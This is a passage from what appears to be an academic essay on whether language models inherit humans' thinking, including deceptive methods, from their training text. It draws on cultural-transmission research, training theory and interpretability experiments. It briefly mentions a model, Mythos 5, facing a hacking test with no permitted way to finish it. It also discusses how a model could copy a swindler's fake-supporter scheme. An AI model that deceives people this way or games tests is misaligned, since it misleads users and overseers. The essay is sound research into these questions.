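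Human readers can usually work out what a writer meant, and Sperber and Claidière explain how in *Defining and explaining culture*. They argue that behavior and artifacts generally contain too little information to determine the mental contents behind them. Learners fill the gaps with knowledge and habits of interpretation they already have, and they end up with similar ideas because they fill the gaps in similar ways. Someone who sees through a swindler's letter relies on a human brain, which the swindler also has. A network has to fill the same gaps with whatever its design and training favor. Books have carried ideas between people for thousands of years, but those readers already had so much in common with the writers that this is weak evidence that books can carry the same mental processes to a network.

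### The soup and the recipe

Blackmore distinguishes copying a product from copying the instructions for making it. Suppose a guest enjoys a pumpkin soup and tries to make it at home from memory of the taste. If the cook accidentally added too much salt, the guest's soup will be too salty as well. The guest may also roast the pumpkin, though the cook boiled it, and never find out. A guest who follows the cook's recipe boils the pumpkin and avoids the accidental salt.

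Biological inheritance passes on instructions for building a body. Blackmore was born with two fingers fused together, but her children have ordinary hands because she passed on her genes, not the shape of her hand. She argues that copying instructions preserves good designs better than copying the product, since damage to one product does not spread to the next.

Human text includes products of thinking, such as a forged reference, and instructions, such as a manual on forgery. But even the manual covers only part of what a forger does. A recipe that says to fry onions until golden depends on a cook who can recognize that color. It does not explain how people do that or how to invent recipes. A text can therefore give instructions for one activity while being only a product of another, the writer's thinking.

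Instructions don't guarantee faithful copying either. Sperber and Claidière imagine a stew that becomes popular in a new country. Cooks there adjust the ingredients, mostly without noticing, until the dish suits the local cuisine and a new recipe has replaced the original.

### Copying the movements or the result

Animal psychologists draw a related distinction between imitation, in which an animal copies the actions it sees, and emulation, in which it aims for the same result by its own means. Blackmore reviews experiments in which children and chimpanzees watched someone open a box containing a reward, using some actions that helped and some that did nothing. When the box was opaque, both groups copied the actions fairly accurately. When it was transparent, so that they could see which actions were useless, the chimpanzees dropped those actions and the children kept performing them. In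 another study, researchers showed two-year-olds, chimpanzees and orangutans how to open a plastic tube. The children mostly copied the demonstration, while the apes tended to smash or tear their way in. Researchers still dispute how well apes can imitate.

An animal can also acquire a behavior without copying another's movements or goal. In England, small birds learned to tear the foil tops off milk bottles and drink the cream, and the habit spread from village to village. Blackmore's earlier *The meme's eye view* accepts the explanation that torn tops merely drew other birds' attention to the bottles. Each bird then learned the skill for itself, using the pecking and tearing it already did to find food.

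Imitation comes closer than emulation to passing on a mechanism, because the learner copies the steps as well as the result. But the learner copies only the visible steps. Sperber and Claidière discuss the bowline, a knot that two people may tie in exactly the same way while representing it differently in their heads. One might recite a rhyme about a rabbit and a tree, while the other relies on the feel of the rope.

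In pretraining, a language model is more like the children than the apes. It has to predict every word, so it copies even verbal tics and irrelevant details. But training scores only the words, so the model imitates the writing and, at most, emulates the thinking. Reinforcement learning can bring it closer to the apes by rewarding a finished task regardless of the steps taken.

Experiments often pass an item down a line of people and record how it changes, as with the star and the scribble. Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, point out that copying and reconstruction often predict the same results in such experiments, and they designed a method to separate the two. Similarly, a good match between a model's behavior and a person's does not by itself show whether the model copied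 the behavior or reconstructed it.

### Can talk build a mind-reader?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers the best reason to think that text could carry mechanisms. She calls what people learn "grist" and the mental processes they learn it with "mills". Nearly everyone agrees that culture supplies grist, such as facts, stories and recipes, but Heyes argues that it also builds some of the mills.

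Heyes thinks that human infants start with tendencies only subtly different from those of other apes, and that a great deal of information from their surroundings then enables them to develop abilities such as imitation and an understanding of other minds. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* reports that many theorists instead assume genetic evolution had to produce such abilities before culture could begin. According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, Heyes's distinctive claim is that cultural evolution can change how cognition works. She calls the resulting abilities cognitive gadgets.

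Heyes argues that adults pass on mind-reading, the everyday ability to work out what other people believe and want, largely through conversation, much as they teach children to read print. A child might hear her father say that Grandma thinks the keys are in the drawer, when the child can see them on the table. Grandma then goes to the drawer. After many such episodes, the child learns to track what someone believes separately from what is true, and can do so in situations that nobody has discussed with her.

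If Heyes is right, a human mind can build part of its machinery from the outputs of others, so outputs can sometimes transmit mechanisms. One such mechanism would be mind-reading, which planned deception requires. Novels, letters and court reports contain many remarks about people's false beliefs, so a network trained on them receives much of the material that, according to Heyes, teaches children to read minds.

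Some evidence counts against a related part of Heyes's theory, her view that people use the same basic learning processes whether they learn from others or alone. *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation?* reports an experiment in which people carried out a sequence of actions after a hand had demonstrated it, after a "ghost" demonstration with no hand, or after reading it as text. If the same processes did all the learning, brain activity while they carried out the sequence should have been the same in each case, but it differed after the hand demonstration. However, activation differences can have several causes, and the experiment did not test whether children learn mind-reading from talk.

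A more serious difficulty is that an adult and a child both have human brains. They may read minds in similar ways because of the conversation between them, or because similar brains develop similar abilities in any talkative household. Sperber and Claidière raise the same possibility about grammar. Children in one community hear different sentences and still arrive at very similar grammars, which would be easier to explain if they shared an evolved device for learning language. Sperber's third condition concerns where the information came from, and psychologists still disagree about how much of it comes from talk. Evolved dispositions and culture may both contribute to mind-reading. A network trained on text could then receive the cultural contribution, but it would need its own substitute for the evolved one.

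Children also learn from more than words. The child in the example sees the keys and watches Grandma walk to the drawer, and her father can correct her if she misunderstands. A network is trained on descriptions of such scenes, though of vastly more scenes than any child witnesses. Heyes's view therefore makes it plausible that a network could learn to represent beliefs from text, but gives much less reason to expect it to represent them in the same detailed way humans do.

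### Phrases, methods and thoughts

Suppose a swindler in a novel invents three people to recommend him for a job. He gives each a different handwriting, sends their letters a week apart, and has one mention a small fault so that the praise seems honest. What could a language model inherit from this novel?

A model could inherit the plot of a book, or a phrase from one of its letters. If the model reproduces a distinctive sentence, the two sentences match, the book helped to cause the output, and the information came from the book. Developers could test this by training a second model without the book or anything that quotes it. The second model should not produce the distinctive sentence, but it would probably still produce a commonplace one, because many other texts contain it.

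The swindler's method is a harder case. The novel contains something like a recipe: invent supporters, make them look independent, space out their messages, and include a minor criticism. A model could apply these steps to a software project, even though the project involves no handwritten letters. It would then have inherited a method from the text, and that method would be part of how it deceives. But the novel contains no instructions for judging whether a criticism sounds honest or noticing that a reader has become suspicious. The model needs some way of doing these things, and a person following the same steps might do them differently.

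It would also be hard to prove that the model had inherited the method. People are more easily persuaded when several others seem to agree, so a system that tried many approaches could discover the use of false supporters without reading about it. Shared arbitrary details, like the accidents in Sperber's scribbles, would be better evidence of copying than the method alone. For example, the model might always use three false supporters and always have the second one raise the doubt, as in the novel, even though nothing about the task requires those details.

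The mental process that produced the novel is even harder to inherit. Its author imagined how an employer would react to each letter, and a network might also come to represent the employer's beliefs. But this similarity would count as inheritance in Sperber's sense only if it came from traces that the author's reasoning left in the words, and not merely from learning to predict text.

### Training on recorded thoughts

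If thoughts are missing from the data, one remedy is to record them. Hu and Clune (2023) tried this in *Thought Cloning*, before models that write out their reasoning became common. They trained an agent to carry out written missions in BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms, doors and colored objects where the agent sees only a small area in front of it. A mission might be to find a box in another room and put it next to a ball.

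The demonstrations came from a program that solves these missions using hand-written rules. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal states into English by fixed rules. When its current aim was to open a red door in order to look around, for example, the recorded thought was "open red door to explore". They produced a million demonstrations that paired such thoughts with actions. One part of the agent learned to generate the thoughts, and another learned to choose actions in light of them. Leaving out what each prediction depends on, training minimized this sum over the steps of a demonstration:

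−Σ [α log p(thoughtₜ) + log p(actionₜ)]

Here p is the probability the agent gave to the recorded thought or action at step t. Hu and Clune set α to 2, which gave the thought term twice the weight of the action term. Behavioral cloning, the usual method, keeps only the action term.

The agent trained on thoughts learned faster than one trained by behavioral cloning and finished with a higher success rate. Its advantage grew on missions that were longer or more complicated than most training missions. A network with nearly the same structure, trained only on actions, also did worse, so the agent's size does not explain its advantage. Recording the thoughts behind behavior can therefore change what a learner acquires, and the difference matters most in unfamiliar situations.

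But the agent did not acquire the program's way of producing thoughts. When Hu and Clune supplied it with the program's own thoughts, it succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions. It did less well when it had to generate the thoughts itself, and they conclude that its high-level thinking limited its success. An earlier version had always received correct thoughts during training, so it had never practiced recovering from a wrong one, and in tests it kept switching between mistaken plans. Gradually making it rely on its own thoughts during training greatly improved its performance.

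Like actions, recorded thoughts are outputs. They show the intermediate steps but not the process that generates each step. The experiment was also unusually favorable because fixed rules tied every recorded thought to an actual state of the program. People who think aloud leave things out and sometimes give reasons that were not their real ones. Hu and Clune warn that an agent trained on human thoughts could learn false but persuasive rationalizations.

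### Related texts and unrelated machinery

Text can pass on wording, plots and explicit methods in the strict sense, and it can pass on reasoning to the extent that someone wrote it down. Whether it can also pass on the process that produced the writing is an open question, and it can't be answered by showing that two texts are similar.

Texts have real family trees, so their resemblance to biological lineages is not superficial. Words with a common ancestor, called cognates, are homologous in the same sense as the bones of an arm and a flipper. English "wheel" and Sanskrit "chakra" are cognates, although few people would guess it from the sound, while English "much" and Spanish "mucho" look related but have separate origins.

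Manuscripts also form families. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand and introduced mistakes, which later scribes copied. Scholars use shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts descend from a common source, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake independently. Correct readings are less informative, since a careful scribe can restore them without having seen another copy. Claidière and colleagues mention a modern equivalent, a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake in her own notes.

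Suppose one scribe understood the Greek he was copying, and another knew no Greek and drew the letters one by one. Their pages could contain the same inherited mistakes and belong to the same branch of the manuscript family. A photograph of either page would belong there too. All three are homologous as texts, even though different processes produced them. Biologists likewise judge homology separately at each level, so they assess digits separately from the processes that form them.

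A language model's deception can be homologous to human deception as a text and as a method, since its wording may descend from human letters and its method from human swindles. This ancestry is equally compatible with the model using a process like the swindler's or a very different one, just as a scribe and a camera can copy the same page by different processes.

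## What a learner fitted to outputs can recover

During pretraining, developers adjust a network to improve its average score at predicting text. The network can recover a writer's way of thinking only if that way of thinking affects the score, or if the network's design happens to favor it.

### What the score depends on

Suppose that writers who begin a sentence with "She took her coffee with" continue it with "milk" 70 percent of the time and "sugar" 30 percent. Let P stand for these frequencies and p_θ for the probabilities that a network assigns. The network's average loss, called the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

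−Σ P(x) log p_θ(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log [P(x) / p_θ(x)]

The sums run over the possible next words x. The first part on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the writers are. Here it is about 0.61, and no network can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the writers' frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. A network that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and training can remove only the 0.08 of it that is divergence.

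The same split holds for whole documents, and nothing about the writers appears in it except P. In symbols:

Pr(network | text, writers' thinking) = Pr(network | text)

The learner therefore cannot distinguish two sources with the same P, however much they write. But P covers drafts, slips, confessions and arguments, and how often each occurs in each context. Two sources that think differently will usually write differently in some context, and the formula rules out recovering only those differences that have no effect on P.

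*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a test to define how closely two sources of text match. A distinguisher is any function that takes a stretch of text and returns yes or no. Two sources are ε-indistinguishable to it if its rates of yes on them differ by at most ε. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that difference to the square root of half the KL divergence between the sources. If the divergence over the stretch is 0.02, no distinguisher's rates can differ by more than 0.1. Because distinguishers take only text as input, a small divergence guarantees that the sources produce similar text but does not establish what an inspection of the network would find.

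### Two clerks

Two clerks can illustrate Millière and Rathkopf's two ways of adding, by procedure and by table. The first adds two-digit numbers by the school method. To add 47 and 85, she adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 4, 8 and 1 to get 132. The second looks up the answer in a table with 10,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers from 00 to 99. If neither makes mistakes, they give the same answer to every two-digit problem, and only longer numbers reveal the difference. Given 347 and 285, the first clerk carries as before and gets 632, but the second has no entry to look up.

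A network trained with the same settings on either ledger would come out the same. It might form something like a table after training on her ledger, or something like carrying after training on his. If it carried after training on his, it could not have inherited carrying from him, because he never carried. If it carried after training on hers, its method would match hers, but her method would not explain the match.

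Real ledgers contain mistakes, which reveal more about how a clerk adds. If the correct sum is 132, a clerk who forgets a carry writes 122, while one who reads the wrong row writes 131 or 133. The two ledgers now have different distributions, so a network has to learn something different from each. But it can match the first clerk's mistakes by giving a little probability to the answer that is ten too low whenever the sum involves a carry. To do that, it has to detect when people tend to forget a carry, but it doesn't have to add by carrying and sometimes forget to carry.

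### How data and capacity narrow the candidates

Besides exposing the table, longer numbers make it too large for a network to store. The 10,000 sums have 199 possible answers, so storing each answer separately takes about 7.6 bits, or 76,000 bits for the whole table. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-type networks can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or adjustable number. At that rate, the table would fill about 21,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A table for three-digit numbers would need about three million, and one for ten-digit numbers roughly a billion trillion. The carrying method hardly grows as the numbers get longer. So no network that anyone could build could reproduce a ledger with sums of many lengths by storing a plain table.

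The same paper reports that, as the training data grew, networks memorized until they reached capacity and then began to generalize. Something other than a full memory can also push a network toward a rule. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on division in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do. They trained each network on half of the division table and tested it on the other half. On a clock with 113 hours, the training half has 6,328 entries, and by their estimate a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize them. The first networks to get nearly everything right, including the unseen half, were slightly smaller than that.

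Larger networks had enough capacity to memorize, but many of them still learned a general solution without memorizing first. Song and Ye attribute this to the relative speed of memorizing and learning the task. They measured how long each network took to memorize an equally large set of random answers and how long it took to master the real task. Networks that took longer to memorize tended to generalize at once. Memorizing gets faster as networks grow, and above a certain size the networks consistently memorized first and generalized later. The size at which the two times were equal did not exactly predict where this change occurred, but the two sizes rose and fell together.

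The variety of the data also affects which strategy a network learns. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers to predict balls drawn from urns with different mixtures of balls. A network can work out which of the training urns the balls are coming from, or it can count the balls drawn so far and estimate the mixture directly, which also works for new urns. The networks behaved as if they used the first strategy when there were few training urns and the second when there were many. For intermediate numbers of urns, they first counted and then, with more training, switched to recognizing the training urns. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted these changes with a model that trades a strategy's fit to the data against its complexity.

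They inferred the strategies from the networks' predictions, without examining their internals. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces a similar change to competing circuits within the network. As the variety of tasks increased, the memorizing circuit formed more slowly, while the generalizing circuit formed at about the same speed.

Varied examples can rule out a lookup table, but they can't distinguish between two methods that are both correct. A third clerk might add 47 and 85 by adding 50 and 85 and taking away 3. He agrees with the carrying clerk on numbers of every length, so a ledger without mistakes can't show which of them wrote it. Human text poses the same problem on a much larger scale. It is varied enough to rule out a network that only stores sentences, but there may be many general ways to predict what people write besides thinking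 as they do.

### What chooses among the rest

A learner's inductive bias is its built-in preference among solutions that fit equally well. In a network, it comes from the arrangement of the layers, the random starting numbers and the procedure that adjusts them. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed how much can depend on it. They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the network openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule and never occur in training. It completed 43.7 percent of them so that the counts still matched.

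The network could not have learned to do so from the training score, which has no term for openings that never occur. To confirm this, Reizinger and colleagues trained two more networks with extra examples, one set chosen to encourage matching counts and the other to discourage it. All three networks reached the same loss on ordinary strings but behaved very differently on strings with those openings.

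Openings that occur very rarely are almost as unconstrained. Suppose a situation comes up once in a billion contexts, and one network gives the right continuation a probability of 1 while another gives it 0.001. The second network's average loss is higher by only 0.000000007. An agent that finds no permitted way to finish a hacking test, as Mythos 5 did in some runs, may be in a situation about that rare in human writing. Its score at predicting text would then be little help in predicting what it will do there.

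One mathematical result seems to count against this, because it shows that a model's outputs can sometimes determine part of its internals. In its last step, a typical language model turns the context into a list of numbers and compares it with a list for each possible next token. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) explains that if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities in every context, their lists must match up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch, provided the lists are varied enough. A learner that had the same form as its source and copied its outputs perfectly would therefore recover the source's final representation, up to such a transformation.

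People don't have this form, as far as anyone knows, and the result does not cover the steps before the last one. The result is also fragile, because Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small divergence while no linear transformation relates their lists. In their experiments with artificial data, wider networks formed more similar representations. That is some reason to think large networks have similar biases, but it does not show that those biases resemble the brain's.

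### The nearest computation a network can express

Bias can only favor solutions that a network can represent, and the source's mechanism may not be one of them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explores this with a source that is itself learning. In his example, a deep Q network, a type of reinforcement learning program, starts from random settings and improves at the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. An imitator watches the whole run and learns to predict each move. Developers then freeze the imitator's parameters and let it play.

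Byrnes first considers an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which no real computer could carry out in full. The imitator considers every possible program, gives more weight to shorter ones and discards those whose predictions fail. Byrnes says it would converge on the actual deep Q network, including its learning rule, but the method guarantees only that its predictions converge. Given the table clerk's ledger, the imitator would give more weight to a short carrying program than to the long table he used, and seeing more two-digit sums would not change that. It would find the true source only where no simpler program has the same output.

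Training a transformer searches a much smaller space, limited to the computations that its fixed series of layers can perform, so at best it finds whichever of these comes closest to the source. Byrnes concludes that a transformer can copy how the deep Q network plays at some stage but not how it learns. The deep Q network changed its parameters over millions of steps. The imitator's parameters are frozen, so it would have to reproduce the effects of those changes using only its activations.

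Byrnes thinks the same is true of people. A model may be good at imitating Joe as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But in his view, it can't imitate the learning that takes Joe from one to the other, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field that no text describes. He adds that letting the model write out its reasoning doesn't change this.

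Byrnes's argument assumes that the parameters stay fixed and that a long course of learning can't fit into the network's temporary activity. He grants that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning while it reads. The second assumption is partly empirical. Experiments on algorithm distillation, which trains transformers on the records of other learning programs, bear on it, but Byrnes hesitates to take them at face value. When commenters proposed systems that keep updating their parameters, he replied that the training code would then be doing the learning, which is no longer imitation. Reinforcement learning after pretraining falls outside his argument for the same reason.

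The conclusion does not necessarily cover every part of deceit. A swindler needs years to become good at lying, but each lie takes him only seconds. A network that could not copy those years of learning might still copy the mental process behind each lie, if its layers can express it.

### Predicting people and being one

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also expects models to think differently from people, but while Byrnes stresses what a network cannot express, Yudkowsky stresses how much the task demands (*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, 2023). Suppose a web page lists the product of two primes and then the primes, as in "8,633, 89, 97". The page's author only had to multiply 89 by 97, but anyone predicting the second number from the first must factor 8,633, and nobody knows a practical way to factor large enough numbers.

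Much ordinary text has the same asymmetry. A scientist can report an experiment's result after running it, but a predictor has to anticipate it. People make mistakes without trying, while foreseeing a particular person's mistakes requires knowing that person well. Yudkowsky compares someone who can do this to an actress, who need not be as error-prone as the person she plays to guess that person's mistakes correctly. He concludes that the training task differs from being human and is harder, so it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

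A critic, replying under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* and on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that the task's difficulty isn't capped at human ability but rejected the last step of the argument. The critic argued that part of what brains do is predict sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be no easier than predicting text perfectly. Brains and networks both fall far short of perfection and have limited resources, but they differ in what they predict and how they are built. Depending on those differences, a network might think as people do or might predict them in a very inhuman way.

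The critic applied this to mistakes. Trying to predict random mistakes would waste a network's limited resources. But when mistakes are systematic, the simplest way to predict them may be to reproduce the process that causes them. On this view, a network might learn to predict when people forget to carry a digit by doing the arithmetic itself and sometimes failing to carry.

Yudkowsky answered that he had been arguing against people who think a system trained on human text can't become smarter than the humans who wrote it. The critic agreed that those people are wrong, but still rightly denied that the difficulty of the task shows how a model thinks. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* adds that, for this purpose, whether the task is different matters much more than whether it is harder. Another participant imagined playing rock paper scissors after seeing the opponent's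 move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the code. But a player who ignores the code can still easily win a third of the time, and we can't infer anything about how that player chooses from the difficulty of perfect play.

In another reply on the EA Forum, a commenter asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. The commenter proposed asking a model to predict how a news story ends, then asking it to predict the words of someone who reasons about the ending step by step. To the extent that the second method gives better answers, the model is benefiting from reasoning steps it copied from people. This would support the continuity view for the steps that people write down, but it would not show how the model produces each step.

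### A crude copy of the mind

Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever as saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes of which the text is a shadow. In a 2025 essay on language models, the Berkeley computer scientist Sergey Levine used a similar image, Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall, but he reached a very different conclusion.

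Levine considers two explanations for why models have mind-like abilities. They may have learned about the world by a simple method like the brain's, in which case studying how they learn could teach us how people do. Or they may have copied what the human mind does by observing what people write. Training would then be a very indirect brain scan that yields a crude copy of human thought processes, but not of the learning that produced them in people.

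If the second explanation is right, it gives the continuity argument much of what it needs. But it moves from copying what the mind does to copying the processes behind it, and the clerks show that the first is possible without the second. Levine's suggestion holds only if the text carries enough traces of those processes, the network can express something like them, and the learner has a bias that favors them over other ways of predicting the same words. These conditions are easier to meet for a "crude" copy, which would have to match a human process only at a coarse level of detail.

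### The objective and the system

Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten) that knowing a network was shaped by prediction does not tell us what it does when it runs. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone who solves a math problem is thinking about math. He is responding to the claim that a language model is only a next-token predictor and does not think at all. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call this kind of dismissal "Justaism" and argue that it needs more justification than its supporters give.

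Alexander also compares how the two systems learn, using predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If so, prediction trained both the child and the network, and calling the network a predictor does not distinguish it from the child.

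Alexander's example of what prediction can produce is a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude tracks its position in the line with helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates these curves to compare quantities. This method would be hard to guess from the training objective. Alexander suspects that the brain's low-level methods are just as strange, and mentions evidence that cells which track location use doughnut-shaped structures in many dimensions.

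His main point depends only on the premise that an objective can be met in many ways, which the clerks illustrate. That premise refutes the claim that a predictor can't think, but it also weakens his further suggestion that, above this low level, people and models both do ordinary thinking. If the objective does not determine what a system is, the fact that people and models both learn by prediction does not show that they learn the same thing. His suggestion also depends on predictive coding being a good account of how people learn.

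### Where the arguments conflict

Byrnes and Levine disagree less than they first appear to. Byrnes denies that a frozen model can copy how a person learns over months. Levine describes a crude copy of finished abilities, which also lacks the learning that produced them. Alexander could accept either a human mechanism or an alien one, since he objects only to inferring the mechanism from the training objective.

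Alexander and Byrnes disagree about how the brain learns. Alexander treats prediction as its most powerful way of learning, so in his view people and language models learn alike. Byrnes holds that people learn during their lives by a form of reinforcement learning that also uses a model of the world. Prediction could have a place in both accounts, but in Byrnes's the drive to get better results also matters, and predicting text supplies nothing equivalent.

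Yudkowsky and Levine disagree most directly over which solution a network with limited resources will reach when it learns to predict people. Neither the training formula nor the difficulty of the task can settle this. For example, a liar might contradict a detail of his own story after an hour of questioning because he can't keep both the truth and the lie in mind. A network could predict the slip by having a similar limit and losing track at about the same point, or by tracking both perfectly and learning when people tend to slip. The two networks would earn the same score on interrogations of the usual length. Their predictions would differ on an interrogation longer than any in the training text if the second network had learned only when people usually slip. Researchers could also tell the networks apart if they could examine how each one stores the story.

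## Experiments comparing a learner's mechanism with its source

Suppose a network learns from records of a delivery driver's routes through a city. It might learn the structure of the world in which the source acted, forming something like a map of the streets, which the records reflect but never show. It might learn an equivalent computation, finding short routes as well as the driver does but by different steps. Or it might learn the source's own procedure, choosing routes as the driver does, say by heading for the ring road and then working inward. Finding one of these in a network does not show that the others are present, since a network with a perfect map could still use it in its own way.

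The continuity argument holds only if the learner uses the source's own procedure, at least at a coarse level of detail. Researchers can check this most easily when they built the source and know how it works.

### Planets without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a simulation of planets orbiting stars. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each written out as a list of positions at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

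To find out whether the network had also picked up Newton's laws, they trained it further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that already kept track of masses and distances should need few examples to learn this. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1 percent of the positions in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other positions were poor.

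The researchers then trained the model on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's law of gravitation. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

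The network had therefore failed to learn an important part of the world's structure, or at least could not use it for a new task. But it may still have learned the source's procedure. Vafa and colleagues report in their appendix that they generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position at a chosen time from the shape of its orbit, so their program did not have to calculate forces either.

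*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used a source that did calculate forces, a program that moved each planet by working out the pull on it at each moment. Liu and colleagues also gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so their network had to learn which bins were neighbors, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues then varied how many earlier positions the network could see.

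A probe is a simple formula fitted to read a quantity off a network's internal activity. When the network had access to 100 positions, probes recovered the measurements of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force less well, at about 0.9. When it had access to only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

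So the same records led one network to something like the source's procedure and another to a different but equivalent computation, depending on how much of the past each received as input. The network with the less faithful mechanism imitated the source's output more accurately over long stretches, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A probe shows only that a quantity is present, not that the network uses it, and orbits are much simpler than human writing. But language models also receive long stretches of the past as input, and developers also select them for how well they predict.

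### The board behind the moves

Othello is a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer, Othello-GPT, that learned to produce legal moves from lists of moves, without seeing a board. The researchers used a probe to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match. This is better evidence than the probe alone because it shows that the network was using the information the probe had found.

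The 2022 paper concluded that the network stored the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported a much simpler, linear code. The first researchers had looked for black and white discs, but the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Othello-GPT had recovered the structure of the game, but in a format that a human spectator would be unlikely to choose.

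*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier studies as showing that the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found the network does this with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules rather than a single general one.

They also ran their own test, in which they briefly trained several types of network on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the current board. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two orders of moves that lead to the same position, and should usually give different answers for different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer not previously trained on Othello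 games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on move prediction had not made the network rely on the board in new tasks.

When Vafa and colleagues trained a different type of network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The network had recovered as much of the board as its original training rewarded. Similarly, a language model could represent what a story character believes well enough to continue the story, but be unable to use that representation for everything a person could.

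### Two ways around the clock

Two networks that learn the same task perfectly may use different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours and found that they learned two different methods.

The first method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, adds 10 and 3 by treating them as angles on a clock face. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three o'clock is at 90. They add up to 390 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 30, which is one o'clock. In the second method, which they call the Pizza, the network finds the midpoint of the straight line between 10 and 3 on the clock face. Seen from the center, that point lies at 15 degrees, and doubling this also gives 30.

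The Pizza can't tell apart the sums of pairs whose numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one such network to a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 percent right, and the complete network made no mistakes.

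The network's design influenced which method it learned. Transformers use attention to combine information from different positions. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock, while weak attention or greater width favored the Pizza. For two years this was a standard example of different mechanisms producing identical behavior.

Two later papers dispute this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks follow one general scheme, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and only the right answer fits all the sets well. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first layer of neurons in one of the original Clock networks arranges the sums in the same flat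 disc as the first layer of a Pizza network. It also reports that the two designs were almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concludes that the Clock as first described does not arise naturally in training.

If they are right, the networks resemble one another more than Zhong and colleagues thought, but that does not mean they resemble the source. The usual way to produce the training answers is to add the two numbers and subtract 59 if the total is 59 or more, and no one has reported a network that does this. Networks of similar design seem to have converged on a computation that suits that design. Whether it counts as one mechanism or several depends on how much detail we include in the diagram, as with the singing grasshoppers.

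### Imitating a learner

These sources all applied a fixed rule. People also learn, and Byrnes doubts that a network with frozen parameters can imitate much of that learning. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is the main attempt to show that such a network can imitate some of it.

In Dark Room, one of the tasks Laskin and colleagues used, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a grid of 81 squares. It observes its own position and gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. The researchers had a reinforcement learning program practice in many such rooms, starting from scratch each time, and saved its whole history, from the first clumsy attempts to the last successful ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the program's next action from its earlier attempts.

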